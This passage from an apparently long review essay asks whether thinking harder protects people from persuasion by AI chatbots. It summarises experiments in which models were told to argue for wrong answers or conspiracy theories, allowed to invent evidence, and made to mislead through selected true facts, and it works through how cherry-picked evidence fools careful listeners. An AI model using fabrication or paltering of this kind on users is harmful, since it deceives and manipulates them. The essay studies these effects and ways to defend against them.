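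Some results suggest that persuasion doesn't depend only on how much the model says. In another variant reported in *Just the Facts*, the researchers told the model to be as brief as it could while still persuading. It wrote half as many words and made about 18 claims instead of 26, mostly by dropping friendly remarks and keeping the evidence. Belief fell by 13.8 points, slightly more than in the ordinary version, though the difference could have been due to chance.

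At the rate of 0.3 points per claim seen in the British experiments, having eight or nine fewer claims should have reduced the persuasive effect by about 2.5 points. The estimates are consistent with a reduction of at most about 1.5 points, which is modest evidence against a simple rule that more claims persuade better. But even 18 claims may be enough to impress someone who only counts them or overwhelm someone who tries to check them.

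People who say they care about evidence also seem to respond to it more. *Just the Facts* reanalyses an earlier experiment on conspiracy beliefs, in which the model's effect was 3.7 points larger for each additional standard deviation in actively open-minded thinking. This is a questionnaire measure of people's willingness to revise their beliefs in light of evidence. People filled in the questionnaire 12 days after the conversation, so some may have described themselves as open-minded because the conversation had changed their minds.

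Deference to AI does not explain much of the persuasion either. People who trusted AI more were persuaded more, but the effect was still 10.7 points among those with fairly low trust. When people explained in their own words why they had changed their minds, most cited facts and logic, and far fewer cited the model's expertise or trustworthiness. These explanations are only a rough guide, since someone who was impressed by the number of facts would probably also say that the facts convinced her.

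If models relied on peripheral cues more than human persuaders did, their effects should have faded faster. In the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, 14 percent of the models' original effect remained, compared with 5 percent of the human persuaders' effect. The human figure was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so we can't conclude that the models' effects last longer, but there is no sign that they fade faster.

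In the same experiments, however, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. The total number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasion between groups, while the number of accurate claims explained 75 percent. Listeners also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. If people were weighing the evidence well, false claims should have had less influence.

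People may still have thought about the claims rather than just counted them. Suppose a model says that a similar policy in Denmark cut hospital waiting times by a fifth. A listener can think hard about whether this applies to Britain, decide that it does, and change her mind, with no way of knowing whether the figure is real. The results on accuracy are consistent with many listeners doing the same, taking in the content and more or less believing it. But they are also consistent with listeners paying little attention, so they are stronger evidence against the idea that people detect false claims than against the central route.

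The case that people use quantity as a cue is strongest for those who know little about the subject. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, asked 120 students to list what they knew about protecting the environment and what they had done to protect it. One or two weeks later, the students read an interview with someone who opposed protecting it. He gave either three strong arguments or three weak ones, in either a short version or one about twice as long with essentially the same information.

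Among the third of students who had listed the least, the longer version moved opinions roughly 1.5 points further on a 15-point scale, and strong arguments worked no better than weak ones. Among the third who had listed the most, length made almost no difference, and strong arguments moved opinions roughly 1.1 points further than weak ones. Students who couldn't judge the arguments seem to have relied on a rule that Wood and colleagues describe as "length implies strength". But the experiment was small, and the overall test of whether length affected the groups differently was not statistically significant.

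Models have a similar advantage with less knowledgeable listeners. In the contest with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the models' lead was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The less knowledgeable would have found more of the claims new, and new evidence should move a careful person more than evidence she has already considered, though they may also have been more impressed by the sheer number of claims. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, which doesn't fit well with the idea that listeners judged by length alone. The 5.4-point lead among better-informed listeners is also too large to attribute to ignorance.

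The test at human speed does not separate these explanations either. Listeners received fewer claims, but they also had shorter messages to examine and over a minute of waiting in which to think of objections. The models may have lost 4 points because they supplied less evidence, or because people had a better chance to find fault with it. Letting a model write at its usual length but delaying each reply by a minute and a half would help to tell these apart. If the delay alone made the model less persuasive, that would suggest that time to think offers some protection.

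Researchers could test whether people weigh claims or count them by adapting the method of the older experiments on comprehensive exams. They could have a model make ten strong claims to some people, and the same ten plus twenty weak ones to others. The longer case should be more convincing to people who count claims, while the weak claims should add little for people who weigh each one, and might make them trust the whole case less.

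## Whether people who think harder are persuaded less

If people can examine a model's reasons during a conversation, those who examine them more closely should be harder to mislead. Researchers have studied this in two ways. Some ask people how much they enjoy thinking, then check whether high scorers change their minds less. Others vary the situation, for example by randomly assigning some people a time limit or paying them for correct answers.

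People who enjoy thinking probably differ from others in many ways. They may know more, trust their own judgment more, or be less inclined to ask a chatbot. Researchers can therefore use a questionnaire to identify people who are harder to persuade, but not to establish that thinking protected them. They can measure the effect of a time limit by assigning it at random, but that effect is evidence about thinking only if the limit doesn't change much else.

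### People who enjoy thinking

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Cameron Jones and colleagues ran four experiments with advisers that were always, sometimes or never right. In the first three, 671 students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. For example, they had to work out on which day a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half its day 10 size. The students got about half the questions right.

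Most of the students then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers had told the model to argue for a particular answer and allowed it to make things up. They warned the students that the model's advice might be wrong and told them to think critically. Afterwards the students filled in a questionnaire that included a measure of need for cognition.

Students who scored one standard deviation higher on need for cognition were 3.9 percentage points less likely to end up with the adviser's answer. If 100 students one standard deviation above the average and 100 students one below it had the same conversations, about 8 fewer of the high scorers would end up with the adviser's answer.

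This finding is tentative because Jones and colleagues had not planned the comparison, and need for cognition was one of ten traits they measured. After they corrected for testing all ten, it still predicted how far students' confidence moved towards the adviser's answer (p = 0.009), but its link with the students' final answers fell just short of significance (p = 0.054). The result also averages over right and wrong answers, so it shows that high scorers resisted the adviser more but leaves open whether they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

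Jones and colleagues suggest that resisting the adviser took effort, because students had to interpret and answer fluent arguments full of information. Students who rated themselves as more expert in a subject did better on the initial questions but were no harder to persuade.

A study in Italy found the opposite pattern. It followed 770 adults who each had four weekly conversations with a model about climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026, *Talk2AI*). People with a higher need for cognition reported more change in their opinions, and the strongest predictor of reported change was trust in language models (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026, *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*).

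The Italian study instead measured persuasion by asking people after each conversation how much it had changed their views. Someone who enjoys thinking may be quicker to notice or admit that an argument has affected her. The study also had no control group. Most people's conviction in their original arguments stayed about the same from week to week, and Carrillo and colleagues interpret the ratings as a sense of having been influenced more than as lasting change. Of the 2,644 people who registered, 770 remained, and people who complete four long conversations are probably more engaged than most.

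The researchers also told the models to point out fallacies in what people had written, rather than assigning them a side to argue. Someone who thinks about a fair criticism of her argument and revises her opinion is deliberating well. Similarly, in the experiments on conspiracy beliefs, where the facts mostly supported the model's position, people who described themselves as more open-minded changed their minds more.

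So thoughtful people may resist a model that often argues for falsehoods and listen to one that offers fair criticism, as we would expect if deliberation makes people more discerning. This is a guess, though, because the studies used different topics, questionnaires and measures of change. Confirming it would require a study that varied whether the model was right and compared thoughtful with less thoughtful people in each case.

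The timing of Jones and colleagues' questionnaires is another problem. Students filled them in after the five conversations, when some had just learned that the adviser had repeatedly fooled them. That might well have made those students less inclined to describe themselves as keen thinkers. The Italian participants filled in theirs before each conversation, which is better.

Even if a thoughtful disposition protects people, advising others to slow down may not help them. Someone who has enjoyed puzzles for twenty years has picked up knowledge and habits that another person can't acquire by concentrating for five minutes.

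### Learning that an adviser is unreliable

Jones and colleagues also varied how often the adviser was right. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. Some students were told the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback.

The table shows the percentage of students who ended up with the adviser's answer after the fifth conversation. In the experiments with unsure students, that conversation was about a question they had little confidence on. In the experiment with confident students, it was about a question they had answered correctly and were very sure of, so even an adviser with a perfect record was now arguing for a wrong answer.

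| | Adviser previously always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure students, with feedback | 95 | 80 | 61 |
| Unsure students, no feedback | 90 | 88 | 89 |
| Confident students, with feedback | 67 | not tested | 21 |
| Confident students, no feedback | 38 | not tested | 48 |

Unsure students would have switched answers about 40 percent of the time by chance, so 89 percent is less extreme than it looks. Confident students would have switched only about 3 percent of the time. Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong in every conversation still persuaded 48 percent of them to give up a correct answer. It was at least as persuasive as the adviser with a perfect record, and the 10-point difference between the two could be due to chance.

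Feedback made such a difference because it gave students information they couldn't get from the conversation. A student who doesn't know when the sourdough will be half its final size has little to check the adviser's explanation against. Once she has seen from the correct answers that the adviser got four questions wrong, she can dismiss its fifth answer without finding a flaw in its argument.

Students also learned from feedback when there was no argument to examine. In the third experiment, some saw only a line from an "LLM Assistant" naming the supposedly correct answer. With feedback, 25 percent accepted the final hint from an assistant that had always been right, and 6 percent accepted it from one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19 and 16 percent. Students therefore seem to have learned from feedback how much to trust the source. In Petty and Cacioppo's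 model, a bad record is a peripheral cue. Knowing about the bad record protected students, but this doesn't show that they could tell when an argument was misleading.

An adviser's bad record might still protect people partly by making them think harder. Jones and colleagues predicted that it would, and that true arguments would then gain a larger advantage over false ones. The results did not support this. True arguments had a smaller advantage in students' confidence when the adviser had always been wrong than when it had always been right, and their advantage in the answers students chose did not clearly differ.

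Students noticed some of the adviser's errors. In the second experiment, where nobody received feedback, they gave higher estimates of how often the adviser had been wrong when it had in fact been wrong. When they disagreed with the adviser during the first four conversations, it persuaded them 83 percent of the time if it was always right and 53 percent if it was always wrong. But by the fifth conversation, its earlier accuracy made no difference to whether it persuaded them. Students had apparently rejected some falsehoods without concluding that the adviser was unreliable.

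Feedback didn't completely close this gap between judgment and behaviour. In the first experiment, students who had seen an adviser fail four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61 percent still accepted its next answer. This counts against the premise that people who find a fault are persuaded less, at least when the fault is in the adviser's record.

People who find fault with what the model said tend to be persuaded less. In *Just the Facts*, some people whose belief in a conspiracy theory had fallen criticized the model when asked what had persuaded them. They made up 22 percent of those whose belief fell by 20 points or less, and 6 percent of those whose belief fell further. But people whose belief fell only a little may have looked for faults afterwards to explain why it hadn't fallen more.

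### When people could tell true from false

The most encouraging result for deliberation is that the model gained more from being right when students were more confident to begin with. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations, from all four experiments, in which the adviser's record could not have revealed the answer. When a student started out 50 percent confident, the model was about equally persuasive arguing for true and false answers. At 90 percent confidence, it was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when arguing for true answers.

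Confidence mainly protected students who were correct. As their confidence rose from 50 to 90 percent, the model's estimated success rate at persuading them fell from 82 to 60 percent. Among students who were wrong, it fell only from 83 to 77 percent. This difference suggests that confidence didn't simply make people stubborn, since stubbornness should have protected wrong answers about as well as right ones.

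The discussion seems to have mattered too. In the third experiment, students who received no feedback accepted bare hints about as often when they were false as when they were true. When students who talked with the model in the first four rounds disagreed with it, they accepted 81 percent of its true answers and 48 percent of its false ones. Perhaps the model's arguments for false answers exposed contradictions. This partly supports the second premise, because the students could apparently use at least part of what they heard to judge whether it was right.

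The model conceded in 11 percent of conversations where it was defending a falsehood to a student who disagreed, but in only 1 of 1,467 where it was defending the truth. On the sourdough question, where it was supposed to argue for day 5, it conceded more than half the time. The correct answer is day 9, because the starter doubles on the last day. When the model conceded, it persuaded only 8 percent of the students who had disagreed with it, compared with 71 percent when it did not.

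Arguing back may therefore protect people partly by making a model abandon its position, but they can't rely on this. In the fourth experiment, which used the newer GPT-5 and left out the questions that had produced the most concessions, the model conceded in none of 702 conversations. Everyone in that experiment received feedback, and some people had a human adviser instead of the model. GPT-5 succeeded 78 percent of the time when arguing for a true answer and 63 percent when arguing for a false one, compared with 65 and 33 percent for human advisers. The gap between true and false answers was smaller for GPT-5 than for human advisers, but not by a statistically significant amount.

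People's confidence is also a poor guide to whether they are safe from persuasion. In these experiments, 45 percent of the answers people gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong. People are most likely to ask a chatbot about things they are unsure of, and when people in the experiments were unsure, the truth had almost no advantage.

Students in the first experiment spent an average of 1.2 minutes on each conversation, although they were allowed five. They earned nothing for correct answers and may not have cared much about physics puzzles, so people with more at stake might examine the arguments more carefully. The warning to think critically did not prevent large effects, but since every student received it, we can't tell whether it helped.

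### Accepting an answer without examining it

A person can adopt a model's answer without being persuaded by its arguments. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call it cognitive surrender when someone adopts an answer with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which someone uses a tool but keeps reasoning, as when a shopper adds up prices on a calculator and notices if the total looks wrong.

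Their three experiments, with a total of 1,372 people, used seven problems from an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test. Each problem has a tempting wrong answer and a correct one that takes some thought. In a well-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. People could ask a chatbot for help as often as they liked. They didn't know that it gave the correct answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, each with a short explanation.

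In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 46 percent of the problems. Those with it solved 71 percent when it was set to be right and just under 32 percent when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on about half the problems, and when they did, they followed it 93 percent of the time if it was right and 80 percent if it was wrong. Having the chatbot raised their confidence in their answers by about 12 points, even though half of its answers were wrong.

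In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds per problem. In the third, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. The table shows the percentage of the time that people who consulted the chatbot followed it.

| | When it was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited time | 80 | 75 |
| 30 seconds per problem | 67 | 72 |
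| No payment or feedback | 88 | 80 |
| Payment and feedback | 92 | 58 |

The time limit did make people reason worse, lowering their accuracy without the chatbot from 47 to 33 percent. But people with unlimited time followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often as people in a hurry, so having time to think was not enough to make them use it. Time may still have helped some people correct the chatbot. When Shaw and Nave pooled the three experiments, people under time pressure were less likely to reject a wrong answer and work out the right one themselves.

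Payment and feedback together worked better. People rejected wrong answers more than twice as often and accepted right ones slightly more often. They had become more discerning, which suggests that they had begun to check the answers. But Shaw and Nave introduced the two together, so we can't say how much each contributed. Even with both, people followed more than half of the wrong answers.

People higher in need for cognition were less affected by whether the chatbot was right, partly because they consulted it less. Among those who did consult it, need for cognition did not reliably predict who would follow its advice in the first or second experiment. But when all three experiments were pooled, those higher in need for cognition were more likely to reject a wrong answer and find the right one. Intelligence had a similar protective effect, but it was only weakly correlated with need for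 cognition in the first experiment, so people higher in need for cognition probably didn't do better just because they were more intelligent.

These results are good evidence that thinking protects people who would otherwise copy an answer, but weaker evidence that it protects people from arguments. Someone who writes "10 cents" because the chatbot did hasn't judged its reasons, and a quick check would reveal the mistake, since if the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the total is $1.20, not $1.10. Someone whom a chatbot has persuaded to oppose a bus lane has already considered its reasons and found them convincing. Telling her to think harder may only make her reconsider the same figures, which she can't check with simple arithmetic.

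It can be hard to tell which of these has happened. Shaw and Nave inferred surrender from people's answers, so they would treat even a careful reader who found the chatbot's explanation convincing as having surrendered. Jones and colleagues' comparison of hints and conversations helps distinguish the two. Among confident students, 17 percent accepted the model's answer when they saw it alone, compared with 42 percent when they talked with the model. Some people will accept an AI's answer without discussing it, but most of the effect on these students depended on the conversation.

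### Trying to make people think more

A limited search found no experiment that randomly varied time to think, distraction or instructions to reflect while a language model was trying to persuade people. Shaw and Nave's time limit comes closest, but their participants were solving puzzles and could ignore the chatbot. The British policy experiments gave people more time by slowing the models down, but the slower models also wrote shorter messages with fewer facts.

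Other studies are relevant but don't test whether people who think harder are persuaded less. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) reports that a complex conversation with a chatbot increased people's mental workload, so such conversations might be a way to distract people. But the experiments measured biases such as a preference for the status quo, not persuasion. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) describes an experiment that offered listeners money to motivate them to reach true beliefs, but it leaves the effects of cognitive style to future research. Some researchers have made people stop and reflect while using AI, but this defence belongs with other ways of noticing manipulation.

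Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tried to increase elaboration through conversation. They ran two experiments in the United States, with 1,862 people on immigration and 1,819 on what schools should teach. In each, GPT-4 argued against the position people had started with, except in control groups that read or talked about board games. People in the other groups received one of four treatments:

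- a single general message
- a single message tailored to their background and views
- a six-turn conversation in which the model argued its case
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the model asked questions and helped people find their own reasons to change their minds

Argyle and colleagues expected each treatment to be more persuasive than the one before, with the interview the most persuasive. Most of the treatments shifted opinions by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and the conversation was not detectably more persuasive than the general message. The interview was often the weakest treatment and had no clear effect on opinions about immigration. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of about 2 points, so a large benefit from conversation is unlikely in this setting.

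One possible reason is that the conversation contained much the same arguments as the message. Argyle and colleagues summarized the model's main argument for each person and found that the summaries overlapped heavily across treatments. If people respond mainly to the arguments, delivering them over six turns might add little. This would fit the conspiracy experiments, where a single message had most of the effect of a conversation.

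The conversation may also have failed to make people think much more. Argyle and colleagues checked that the treatments used different kinds of messages, but that doesn't show that people thought about them differently. People taking an online survey can type six short replies without thinking very hard, and those who read a single message can think about it for as long as they like. The researchers acknowledge that careful thought might require more motivation than people have in an experiment like theirs.

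They also suggest that theories of elaboration may need revision, but their result is compatible with the Elaboration Likelihood Model even if the conversation did make people think more. In that model, more thought helps a persuader only if the thoughts are mostly favourable. The conversation could have won over some people and provoked objections in others, leaving the average unchanged. To test this, the researchers would have had to vary the strength of the arguments, as Petty and colleagues did in the comprehensive exam study, as well as the format.

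The motivational interview's weak performance is also hard to interpret. It required more reflection than the other treatments, but the researchers had told the model not to introduce new arguments. People therefore had to reflect mostly on what they already knew, which had led them to the opposite view.

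## Selected and false evidence: where careful reasoning goes wrong

More reflection helps only if misleading reasons look worse than sound ones when examined, which is the third premise of the argument for protection. An invented statistic can look just like a real one. A persuader can also mislead with selected evidence, facts that may each be true but are chosen because they favour one side. A listener could confirm every fact and still reach the wrong conclusion.

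### Eight true findings out of twenty

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 75 percent is the same as odds of 3 to 1. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting a piece of evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change how confident anyone is in the claim.

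Suppose the chatbot arguing that bus lanes ruin shops is talking to a listener who gives the claim even odds of being true. There are 20 studies of streets with new bus lanes. If the claim is true, each study has a 60 percent chance of finding that sales fell. If it is false, the chance is 40 percent, because sales sometimes fall for other reasons. The chatbot accurately describes eight studies that found a fall.

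Each of these findings has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. If the chatbot had picked eight studies at random and all had found a fall, the listener should multiply her odds by 1.5 eight times. That gives odds of about 26 to 1, or a probability of 96 percent.

But the chatbot picked these studies because they found a fall, so the listener has learned only that at least eight of the 20 did. Even if bus lanes did no harm, eight of the 20 would find a fall on average. The probability that at least eight do is 98 percent if the claim is true and 58 percent if it is false, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.7. She should therefore be only 63 percent confident in the claim.

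Now suppose that she doesn't think about selection and takes each finding at face value. Her confidence then depends on how many findings she takes in:

| Findings she takes in | Her confidence that bus lanes ruin shops |
|---|---|
| 2 | 69% |
| 4 | 84% |
| 8 | 96% |

The right answer is still 63 percent. If she is distracted and takes in only two findings, she is wrong by about 7 points. If she follows all eight, she is wrong by more than 30. The careful listener gave each finding the weight it would deserve in a random sample, but she was mistaken about how the findings had reached her, and she wouldn't discover that by rereading them.

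Eight good findings are weaker evidence when the persuader has more studies to choose from. If there had been only ten studies, 93 percent confidence in the claim would be about right. With 50 studies, the right level would be 50 percent, because at least eight would almost certainly find a fall whether or not the claim was true. Language models have learned from so much text that they can probably find eight facts for either side of most public questions.

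Discounting all evidence also leads to errors, because it makes a listener harder to persuade without helping her tell honest evidence from selected evidence. Suppose an honest librarian draws eight studies at random and they all find a fall. A listener who suspects the librarian of selecting them will be only 63 percent confident when she should be 96 percent confident, which is as large an error as the trusting listener makes with the chatbot.

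In the example, all the findings are interchangeable, but real studies differ in quality. A careful reader might notice that all eight studies were small or that they all came from one city, and someone who knows the field might remember studies the chatbot left out. Careful reading helps in those cases, but only because the flaw is visible in the text or the reader already knows something the text omits.

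### When scepticism brings out the missing facts

A suspicious listener can sometimes force a persuader to tell her everything. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses a salesman who knows several facts about a product and may conceal any of them but can't lie, perhaps because advertising laws forbid it. If the buyer can tell when he is concealing something, she should assume it is very unfavourable. A salesman with middling news would then rather reveal it than have her assume the worst. Once salesmen with middling news reveal it, silence suggests something worse still, so those with slightly bad news reveal theirs too. Hiding facts therefore gains the salesman nothing, and he discloses everything that matters to the buyer's decision.

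Suppose the listener in the bus lane example knows that there are 20 studies and that the chatbot could have described them all. She should conclude that the other 12 did not find a fall, because mentioning a ninth study that did would have helped the chatbot's case. Each of those 12 has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 ÷ 0.6, so eight of them cancel out the eight favourable findings and four are left against the claim. Her odds drop to about 0.2 to 1, or 16 percent.

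This listener only has to know how much she hasn't heard, so she doesn't need to be good at spotting bad arguments. Milgrom acknowledges that this assumption is extreme, since the buyer must in effect be able to verify statements like "I have reported everything I know."

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman shows her the most favourable ones, and she assumes that the rest are no better than the worst she has seen. The listener who stopped at 63 percent reasoned this way. Her scepticism corrected her estimate but didn't reveal the missing studies. A 14-minute conversation with a chatbot resembles this version more than the first, except that the listener usually doesn't know how many facts the chatbot chose from. Milgrom suggested studying sellers whose stock of facts the buyer can't verify, but did not pursue the idea.

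In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) tested how well people allow for the fact that evidence has been selected. In their laboratory game, based on Milgrom's model, a sender knew the true state and saw genuine but imperfect signals of it. The sender could show a receiver up to one signal in some conditions and up to three in others, and the receiver then guessed the state. Receivers did best by guessing accurately, while senders did best when receivers guessed high. Senders had 10 signals to choose from, 50, or only as many as they were allowed to show, and both players knew the number.

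Senders showed more favourable signals when they had more to choose from, and receivers became more sceptical in response. So people understand that a persuader with a lot of evidence can pick the best of it. But receivers didn't discount the signals enough, and their guesses were too high in every condition. They made larger mistakes when senders had selected or concealed evidence than when the evidence was unselected. Someone talking to a chatbot has to guess how much evidence it chose from, so she may well do worse than these receivers.

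When the true state was low, a minority of senders consistently withheld the high signals that would have misled receivers, so the signals gave receivers more information than the theory predicted.

Farina and colleagues also considered requiring senders to disclose as many signals as the format allows. They concluded that this would do little when senders have many signals to choose from, because they rarely leave a slot empty anyway. A rule requiring chatbots to support their claims with evidence would probably have the same weakness.

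### How to steer a rational judge

Even a listener who reasons perfectly and knows exactly what the persuader is doing can be persuaded. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge who wants to reach the right verdict. Both initially believe there is a 30 percent chance that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to call. The law requires him to report the full result honestly, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation.

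With no investigation, the judge would always acquit, because innocence is more likely than guilt. With a perfect investigation, she would convict the 30 percent of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and also for three in seven innocent ones. For 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Investigation points to guilt | Investigation points to innocence |
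|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

When the investigation points to guilt, the defendant is guilty in 30 cases out of 60. The judge is then equally willing to convict or acquit, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts. A slightly more accurate investigation would give her a reason to prefer conviction. She therefore convicts 60 percent of defendants, even though she knows that only 30 percent are guilty.

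She reaches the right verdict for 70 of the 100 defendants, convicting the 30 who are guilty and acquitting 40 of the innocent. She would have done just as well by acquitting everyone without hearing evidence. Thinking harder wouldn't help her, because she hasn't made a mistake. She needs a better investigation, which the prosecutor controls.

Bayes' rule limits this kind of steering. The judge's confidence in guilt rises to 50 percent in 60 cases and falls to zero in the other 40, so on average it stays at 30 percent, where it began. No investigation the prosecutor could design would raise a rational judge's average confidence in guilt, even if it changed her decisions.

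### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Unlike the prosecutor, a language model can invent evidence. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only those who answered between 25 and 75 could take part. The researchers then randomly assigned a model to argue for or against the theory, and in every experiment except the third, they let it invent evidence. A separate fact-check classified 91 percent of the theories as false.

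The table shows how far belief moved in the direction the model was arguing for.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

When GPT-4o was free to invent evidence, it was about as good at promoting the theories as at debunking them. The newer models changed people's beliefs more, and whether promoting or debunking worked better varied by model. The experiments had no control group that talked about something else, so we can be more confident in the total gap between the promoting and debunking groups (about 25 points for GPT-4o) than in how much of it came from each.

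People knew that some of what they read might be inaccurate, but not that the model had been instructed to argue one side. If they had known this and fully allowed for it, they should not have become more confident, on average, in theories that were mostly false. In the first experiment, they rated the model as about equally unbiased whichever side it took. They seem to have treated an advocate's evidence as if it came from an impartial informant, the same mistake as treating the eight bus lane studies as a random sample.

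People's ratings are a more direct test of the third premise. In the first experiment, they rated the strength of the model's arguments 4.11 out of 5 when it promoted a theory and 3.84 when it debunked one. They also said they had learned more from the promoting model, found it more collaborative, and came away trusting AI slightly more. The pattern was similar with standard GPT-4o. Costello and colleagues suggest this may be partly because people had picked theories they found somewhat credible, so the debunking model had to challenge their judgment.

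By contrast, in a pooled analysis of all four experiments, limited to conversations in which the model followed its instructions, people rated the debunking model somewhat higher on a combined measure of strength, informativeness, collaboration and impartiality. The two results are hard to reconcile, so it isn't clear which side people found more impressive overall. But the debunking model's advantage did not clearly depend on how many of the claims were false, which suggests that people weren't detecting the falsehoods.

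The truth did have an advantage in producing large changes of mind, which the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16 percent of people moved at least 40 points when the model debunked their theory, compared with 7 percent when it promoted it. The promoting model more often persuaded people that the theory might have some truth to it, while the debunking model more often persuaded them to give it up.

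### Misleading people with accurate claims

Most of what GPT-4o told people in favour of these theories was accurate. In the second experiment, 23 percent of the standard model's checkable claims for a theory were false, compared with 5 percent of its claims against one. Even in the quarter of conversations promoting a theory where the model's claims were most accurate, belief in the theory rose by 11.5 points. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. The model can stress suggestive facts, leave out the context that would explain them, or put two true claims side by side so that they seem to imply a third.

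In the third experiment, the researchers told the model to always use accurate, truthful arguments. The share of its claims supporting a conspiracy theory that were false fell to 6 percent. As the table shows, the model lost well over half of its power to promote conspiracy theories but little or none of its power to debunk them. In the British experiments, accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose, but here the model could be both accurate and persuasive when it argued against a conspiracy theory.

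Some of this improvement came from the model, not the listeners. In 15 percent of conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory as instructed, and it often argued against it while setting out the facts. Belief in the theory fell by about 14 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was still 64 percent as large as when it could make things up. Since few of its claims were now false, most of that effect probably came from how it selected true facts.

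Among conversations where the model would have argued for either side, accurate promotion was about 3 points less persuasive than accurate debunking. The third premise predicts this kind of truth advantage, but the difference is small and comes from an exploratory analysis that only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045).

The model's behavior mattered more. In the fourth experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was allowed to invent evidence, like the other models, but 62.5 percent of the time it argued against the theory it was told to promote. Belief fell by an average of 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. Like the scrupulous senders in the laboratory game, it usually did not exploit its advantage. Claude, Gemini and Grok nearly always complied, and between 41 and 89 percent of the claims they made for the theories were false. People's own judgment protected them no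 better with these models than with GPT-5.2, but the two groups ended up believing very different things.

### Correcting the damage

Everyone who had heard a model promote a theory then learned that it might have lied to them. They next talked with a new instance of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim. In the first experiment, this correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. In the second, it lowered belief by 15.4 points, to about 3 points below its starting level. One participant was 49 percent sure at the start that the government uses chemical trails from aircraft to control behaviour, 99 percent sure after talking with the first model, and 10 percent sure after the correction.

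In the fourth experiment, a second model also corrected false claims in the debunking conversations, to test whether these corrections worked only because people believe whichever model they heard last. The effect of debunking survived, so people didn't return to their old view whenever a second model found errors in what the first had said.

Still, the success of the corrections is more encouraging about correction than about deliberation. People had already had a chance to examine the false claims, and most became more confident anyway. They changed their minds when they were told that the model might have deceived them and given the facts they were missing. The researchers also measured belief immediately after the correction, and few people outside an experiment get a point-by-point rebuttal right after hearing a falsehood.

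People were more cautious about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, they wrote social media posts about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share them. Debunking cut the share of people who would post in favour of the theory by 24 percentage points and raised the share who would post against it by 22. Promotion had much less effect. Claude and Grok each increased pro-conspiracy posting by about 9 percentage points, which was not quite statistically significant, even though they had raised private belief by more than 20 points on the 100-point scale.

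Costello and colleagues think people may be more careful about claims that could be false when they share them, because sharing falsehoods can damage their reputation. If so, people have some doubts that they don't apply when they are only deciding what to believe. But the posts were never published, so the study measured intentions to share rather than behaviour.

### Should people trust their own judgment of an argument?

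The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber are more hopeful about how people handle arguments. According to their argumentative theory of reasoning, people evolved the ability to reason mainly to convince others and to evaluate what others tell them. People are lazy and biased when they look for reasons for their own opinions, because they can leave it to the other side to find the flaws. They are more demanding when someone else tries to convince them, because anyone who accepted every argument would be easy to exploit.

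Some of the best evidence for this comes from groups working on logic puzzles. Most people get certain puzzles wrong on their own, but in a group discussion, a member who has the right answer can usually convince the others by explaining it. The older finding that attentive students prefer strong arguments to weak ones also fits the theory. Costello and colleagues cite Mercier's work as a reason to expect models to be more persuasive when arguing for the truth, because true claims usually have more and better evidence behind them.

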